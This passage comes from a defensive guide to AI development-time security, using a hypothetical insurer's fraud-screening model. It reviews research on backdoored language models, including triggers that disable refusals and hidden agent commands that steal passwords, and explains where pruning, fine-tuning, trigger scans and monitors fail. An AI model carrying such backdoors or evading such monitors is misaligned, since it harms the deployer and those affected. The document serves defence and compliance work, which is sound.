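#TRAIN ADVERSARIAL adds slightly altered inputs with correct labels, so that small changes stop affecting the model's decision. It can help when the trigger is itself a small change, such as a faint mark on a stop sign. The name of a repair shop is an ordinary part of a claim, so the insurer would gain little.

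#MODEL ENSEMBLE splits the training data at random, trains a model on each part and compares their outputs. A model that disagrees with the others may have learned from poisoned data. Suppose the insurer makes ten parts of 20,000 records that do not overlap. Three poisoned records can reach at most three models, and the other seven outvote them. With 100 poisoned records, the chance that any part escapes is only about 0.03%, so almost certainly all ten models see some. OWASP accordingly warns that ensembles work less well as poison increases.

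The research on how many poisoned records a backdoor needs makes ensembles look somewhat better than this suggests. Each of the ten models would see only about ten poisoned records, which may be too few for any model to learn the backdoor. This is an inference that the insurer would have to test. It would also have to run ten models, each trained on a tenth of the data. All ten would start from the same downloaded base model, so a backdoor in that model could reach them all.

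### Cleaning a finished model

The buyer of a poisoned model cannot filter, enlarge, distort or split the data it was trained on. The insurer has this problem with its base model, but it can take these measures with its own claims data.

One remaining option is adversarial robust distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first on clean and slightly altered inputs. OWASP also mentions ensembles, but the buyer would have to build one from different suppliers' models. The main control left is #POISON ROBUST MODEL, which covers three ways to weaken a backdoor in a trained model.

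Pruning removes neurons that the model doesn't need for its normal work, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Hughes and colleagues tried this on their collection of about 800 backdoored language models. Removing half of certain components cut the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative were harder to remove. At 90% pruning, those backdoors became more effective, while the models' knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

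Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on trusted data to overwrite the backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw one of their backdoors fade slowly under continued clean training. Hu and colleagues put their models through three stages of clean fine-tuning, and the strongest backdoor did not fade. The share of prompts on which it worked at least once in 32 attempts was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The insurer's own fine-tuning therefore may not remove a backdoor from the base model.

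Selective Amnesia removes a backdoor by fine-tuning the model in two steps, and engineers don't need to know the trigger to use it. They first train the model on clean data with random labels, which erases both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its proper task. They then restore that ability with a small set of correctly labelled data. OWASP states that 0.1% of the original training data can be enough, and that in a test on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the method was about 30 times faster than retraining.

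These figures come from small image models. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 0.1% is 60 of them, and retraining from scratch takes little compute anyway. A language model's abilities come from a huge body of text that the buyer doesn't have. Erasing them could do damage that a few hundred labelled claims cannot repair.

### Searching for a backdoor without the training data

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether a defender who has the model and knows which bad behaviour to look for can find the trigger. In the best method, which was simple, they added about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list, and a real defender's list might not include it. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the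 trigger, and instead produced text that makes a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

Other methods depend on similar advantages. When Pallakonda and colleagues made their models' output much more random, the hidden command appeared in responses to 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. They could recognise it because they had planted it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a scanner that generates random text and looks for traces of a memorised trigger. One backdoor's trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 outputs was related to it.

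Buyers should also ask a scanner's maker what share of the models it was tested on had backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests in which about half did. If only one in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, a scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will raise about 50 false alarms for each backdoored model. An alarm is a reason to investigate the model or choose another, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

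### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

None of these methods is reliable, so OWASP stresses a fallback for every kind of poisoning, limiting the harm a misbehaving model can cause. This works whether the poison came from the claims or the base model, and it also helps with honest mistakes.

#LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE restricts what the model can read and do. The insurer's model has to read one claim and return a recommendation. It doesn't need access to the payment system, other customers' files or the internet. The surrounding software has to enforce these limits, because a poisoned model may ignore instructions in its prompt.

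#OVERSIGHT means that people or automatic rules check what the model produces. It suits agents well, since a harmful command has to appear before it can run. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier screens each command and a language model judges the suspicious ones. It caught every theft of passwords and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the thefts used the same command, however, so its success against others is unknown.

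The insurer has a harder problem because a corrupted recommendation to pay looks like a correct one. Rules about totals can help, such as a limit on what one repair shop can receive in a month before someone investigates. Staff can also release large payments themselves, after reading the claim rather than the model's summary. But people who approve almost everything soon stop looking closely, which OWASP calls approval fatigue.

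Random audits also help. Suppose staff reassess 5% of approved claims without seeing the model's recommendation. If the ring files 60 claims and the model approves them all, the chance that at least one is audited is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If staff audit 1% of approved claims instead, the chance falls to about 45%. The auditor still has to recognise the fraud, and until that happens the monthly limit caps what the ring can earn.

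## Checking the work against ISO/IEC 27090 and the EU AI Act standard

Auditors and regulators usually want to compare security work with a recognised standard. Three documents are relevant to development-time threats, but they differ greatly in authority.

The AI Exchange is voluntary and free, and its text can change at any time. ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, has a fixed text, published on 14 October 2026. It provides international guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI.

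prEN 18282 is a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, which have to meet detailed requirements under the EU AI Act. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing it, and the May 2026 text is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The finished standard will become a harmonised standard if the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it will then be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following the draft gives no such presumption.

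### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The draft supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The article describes model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, but does not define confidentiality attacks.

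These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I.

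The hypothetical insurer's model may not be high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, and a model that screens claims for fraud does neither. The insurer should get legal advice on this, especially if it later wants to use the model's results to set premiums. If the model is high-risk, the insurer counts as its provider because it develops the system and puts it into service under its own name.

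### Where the European draft stands

CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. In an enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote. The Lithuanian member of CEN-CENELEC held its enquiry from 15 May to 14 July. As of early December, the overall result does not appear to be public. Outsiders generally have trouble following the process, and on 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

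A formal vote normally follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary exception for AI standards, under which a standard goes straight to publication after a positive enquiry and comments are held for the next version. If the exception is applied to prEN 18282, the first edition will probably resemble the May draft, including any faults that commenters found. It is uncertain whether this will happen, because the Lithuanian project entry still lists a formal vote.

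In June, the catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date and marked the draft as not harmonised. As of 21 October, the only harmonised standard for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, eleven weeks later. If the cybersecurity standard took as long, the Commission would cite it around the end of March 2027, though this is a rough estimate. CEN and CENELEC have already missed two deadlines for the AI standards, in April and August 2025, so the insurer should have a plan that doesn't depend on the cybersecurity standard.

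### How much came from the AI Exchange

According to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, the project contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282 and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090. EU member states elected its founder, Rob van der Veer, as co-editor in the European work.

The 70 pages cannot all have survived as written. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, had 46 pages, and the German edition of the European draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has 57. The 70 pages are better understood as material that the committees could shorten, merge or drop.

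Van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board in *OWASP's role in standardization* that the European working group had approved a security standard that the AI Exchange had contributed to, and that the standard had gone out for consultation that February. He also proposed a press release about OWASP's leading role. The message is good evidence that OWASP took part, but the enquiry draft came 15 months later, so the message can't show how much of the earlier text is still in the draft.

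The texts provide some evidence of OWASP's influence. Both the European draft and the AI Exchange give "causative attack" as another name for data poisoning. The European draft took its definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090, which proves a link between the two standards. The shared term is weak evidence of OWASP's influence, because researchers have used it since at least 2006. The European draft and the AI Exchange's description of data leaks also share a much rarer phrase, "exposure-restricted data", meaning data that would create an unacceptable risk if the wrong people saw it.

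Even a rare phrase shared by the documents doesn't show which one borrowed from another. The AI Exchange's roadmap includes a project to bring research for the European standard back into the guide, so wording could have been copied in either direction. The overlap makes the documents easier to use together, but it also means that agreement among all three doesn't make a control more credible.

### Matching the six threats to clauses

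Clause 10 of the European draft groups the measures for each main type of attack under the five verbs of Article 15(5). In the draft, "control" covers only measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack, whereas the AI Exchange uses the word for any countermeasure. #LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE is a control in both senses, but #SEGREGATE DATA would mostly belong under "prevent".

Few of OWASP's listed controls for poisoning cover how to respond to an attack. A team using them should add a plan for who takes a suspect model offline and which earlier version replaces it.

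For the EU AI Act standard, the table below follows the draft's contents list, scope and definitions. For ISO/IEC 27090, it follows the outline in *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) by IsecT, a security consultancy. That outline does not number the individual threats within clause 6.

| Threat | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 27090 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1, 11.4, Annex D | Clauses 6 and 7, Annex A; Annex C for federated learning | Close |
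| Direct model poisoning | Probably 10.2 and 11.4; Annex D | Clauses 6 and 7, Annex A; possibly Annex B | Uncertain, since the draft's scope mentions only pre-trained components |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | 10.2, 11.4, Annex D | Clauses 6 and 7, Annex A | Close if the team trains the model further, less clear if it doesn't |
| Training and test data leak | 10.4 if the data leaks through the model; Annex D | Clauses 5 to 7, Annex A; possibly Annex B | Partial |
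| Model leak | 10.4 if someone extracts the model through queries; Annex D | Clauses 6 and 7 on model theft, Annex A; possibly Annex B | Partial |
| Source code and configuration leak | No clear clause; possibly Annex D | Clause 5; possibly Annex B | Weak |

Clause 11.4 covers tests of resistance to poisoning, and Annex D is a binding list of AI-specific assets. In ISO/IEC 27090, clause 5 covers ordinary information security, clause 6 types of compromise, and clause 7 mitigations. Annex A maps attacks to assets and life-cycle stages, and Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks.

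The draft's definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while it runs. A team that records manipulation of augmentation data as a runtime threat, as recommended earlier, should therefore add a reference to clause 10.1.

### Theft from a development server

One thief could send the insurer's model thousands of claims and train a copy on the answers, while another could use a stolen password to download the fine-tuned parameters. The European draft clearly covers only the first theft.

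The draft defines a confidentiality attack as one that compromises the confidentiality of an AI system, "for instance" by extracting information about training data or model parameters. That wording could include the stolen password. But according to a note to the definition, such attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", and the examples are all attacks through the running model. The introduction also puts conventional cybersecurity outside the scope, although it remains necessary. An annex recommends including AI in the organisation's information security management, but the annex is informative, so it contains no requirements.

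The safer reading is that preventing someone from copying parameters, claim records or code from a server is mainly a matter for other standards, such as ISO 27001. If the insurer relied on clause 11 alone, it could complete every test there and still leave its storage open to anyone with an old password. Other EU laws also apply to that storage, since the General Data Protection Regulation requires security for the personal data in the claims and the Digital Operational Resilience Act sets rules for the computer systems of most insurers.

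Tampering raises a similar question, because Article 15(5) requires the system to resist attempts to alter its outputs, including by breaking into the server and changing the model's parameters. If the final standard leaves such break-ins to conventional security, following it may not give a presumption of conformity on that point. Annex ZA is the first part of the finished standard to read, because it shows which parts of the AI Act the standard is meant to cover.

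### What only the full texts can settle

The full texts of both standards cost money. DIN offers the European draft for about €150, which is little compared with the cost of designing controls around a wrong guess. A team that buys both standards should look for answers to these questions:

- Does clause 10.2 cover tampering with the team's own model, or only with supplied components?
- Do the preventive measures in clause 10.4 include access rights and encryption for stored parameters?
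- Does Annex D list training code and configuration? The draft defines configuration as settings that influence the model's behaviour, which suggests that it matters somewhere.
- What do clauses 11.4 and 11.9 require of a poisoning test and its pass mark?
- Which of the AI Exchange's controls appear in clause 7 of ISO/IEC 27090, and with what warnings?

The European draft took its definition of data poisoning from the 2025 version of ISO/IEC 27090, so the team should also check whether the published ISO/IEC 27090 kept that definition.

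### Reading the AI Exchange's gap notes

Under most controls, the AI Exchange lists relevant standards and adds a "gap" note on how fully each one covers the control. A company that already holds an ISO certificate can use these notes to see what is missing. In the August 2026 text, OWASP assesses four standards or series as follows.

| Standard | Subject | Coverage of development-time controls |
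|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Managing information security | Doesn't mention the engineering environment explicitly, but can cover it if the team adds the AI assets |
| ISO 27002 | Catalogue of security controls | Full for monitoring; partial for separating environments; nothing on data provenance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI | Brief mentions of data security, quality and provenance |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Data quality for machine learning | Minimal, with no methods for detecting malicious changes |

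The note on separating environments shows why an ISO 27001 certificate can mislead. Control 8.31 of ISO 27002 separates development, testing and production, on the usual assumption that the sensitive data is in production. In AI projects, it is usually in development, so a company can follow the control and still give every data scientist access to every claim. An auditor should ask for the list of assets the certificate was based on. If training data and model parameters are not on the list, the certificate is little evidence that they are protected.

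The note on supplier controls rates the coverage in ISO 27002 as full but adds that data provenance is missing, so a team should treat the coverage as partial. OWASP expects ISO/IEC 5181 to fill the gap, but in August listed it as still in preparation.

OWASP marks six controls as not yet covered by any ISO/IEC standard: #CONF COMPUTE, #FEDERATED LEARNING, #MODEL ENSEMBLE, #MORE TRAIN DATA, #TRAIN DATA DISTORTION and #POISON ROBUST MODEL. These notes predate ISO/IEC 27090, and the one for #FEDERATED LEARNING is out of date because Annex C of the new standard is about federated learning. The annex may treat the technique as a source of risk as much as a protection, so the annex alone is not a reason to adopt it.

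The four notes on poisoning controls may also be out of date. ISO/IEC 27090 explains how to detect and mitigate data and model poisoning, but IsecT's outline does not name the techniques. The same goes for confidential computing. The criticism of the ISO/IEC 5259 series still holds, but a team can no longer assume that ISO has no guidance on detecting poisoned data. The notes on ISO 27001 and 27002 are largely unaffected, because a new standard on AI threats does not change their contents.

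### Insiders and accidents

IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries. IsecT thinks the standard largely disregards insider threats and accidents, such as design flaws, bugs and power failures. Its earlier post on the final draft, *AI security standard 27090* (2026), called these risks "underrepresented" and cited the opening of clause 5, which is about attacks.

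Leaving out accidents is defensible in a standard about security threats, since other standards deal with reliability. The point about insiders is more serious, because an employee who sells the insurer's parameters is a deliberate attacker who doesn't need to break in.

The AI Exchange covers insider threats better. It lists insiders as a possible source of both data poisoning and model leaks, and two of its measures, staff screening and confidential computing, can help protect against them.

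It covers some accidents but not others. A data leak can result from "an unintended failure", and integrity checks are supposed to catch mistakes as well as tampering. But false information that enters the training data by accident is outside its scope, even though it can damage a model just as planted information does. The insurer would have to find mislabelled claims through ordinary quality control.

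The European draft may have a similar weakness. Its introduction and Article 15(5) both refer to "unauthorized third parties", and a lawyer could argue that a data engineer with a valid password is neither unauthorised nor a third party. The insurer should still include its own staff and the contractor's labellers in its threat analysis, because the fraud ring would probably approach them first.

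### The insurer's file

If the model turns out to be high-risk, the insurer will need documents that let an outsider follow its reasoning from each asset to the test of each measure. Clause 12 of the draft sets out the documentation requirements, but only its headings are free to read, so the contents suggested here are an interpretation.

| Evidence | What the insurer keeps | Draft clauses |
|---|---|---|
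| Assets and circumstances | Owner, location, version and hash of the claim records, base model, fine-tuned add-on file and code; a record of who can reach each | 6, 12.2, Annex D |
| Vulnerabilities and threats | The six threats with a realistic route for each, such as a bribed labeller, and the reason for setting any aside | 7, 8, 12.3, 12.4 |
| Risks | Estimates of likelihood and harm; who accepted the remaining risk, and when | 9, 12.5 |
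| Measures | What prevents, detects, responds to, resolves and contains each attack, with logs or settings as proof | 10, 12.6 |
| Tests | Model version, method, pass mark, result and any repairs | 11, 12.6 |
| Instructions for use | What claims staff may rely on, and when they must investigate | 12.7 |

The insurer should set the pass mark before it runs a test. Suppose it requires its filter to find at least 85 of the 100 planted test records, and the filter finds 90. The filter passes, but with so few records its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. The file should therefore give the number of planted records as well as the percentage. It should also describe how the records were made, because a filter may find clumsy imitations more easily than a fraud ring's claims.

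Tests also go out of date, and the draft has a clause on life-cycle events that trigger new ones. The insurer's own list should include retraining, a new base model and a change of labelling contractor. Each result should carry the hash of the model it applies to, so that nobody mistakes it for evidence about a later version.

Evidence about access rights, encryption and attempts to steal the add-on file belongs in the same record, even if the final standard leaves these to conventional security. The AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system enters service. Smaller companies may have less to write. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments simplified their documentation duties.

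The draft lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided that it justifies them in the technical documentation. The insurer will need this option for its base model, because it cannot filter training data that it has never seen. In the documentation, the insurer should name the measure it cannot apply, explain why, and show that it asked the developer for information. It should then describe the alternatives, such as searches for triggers, monthly payment limits and random audits, with test results for each. The insurer cannot justify an exception in this way for its own claims data, because it can filter that data itself.
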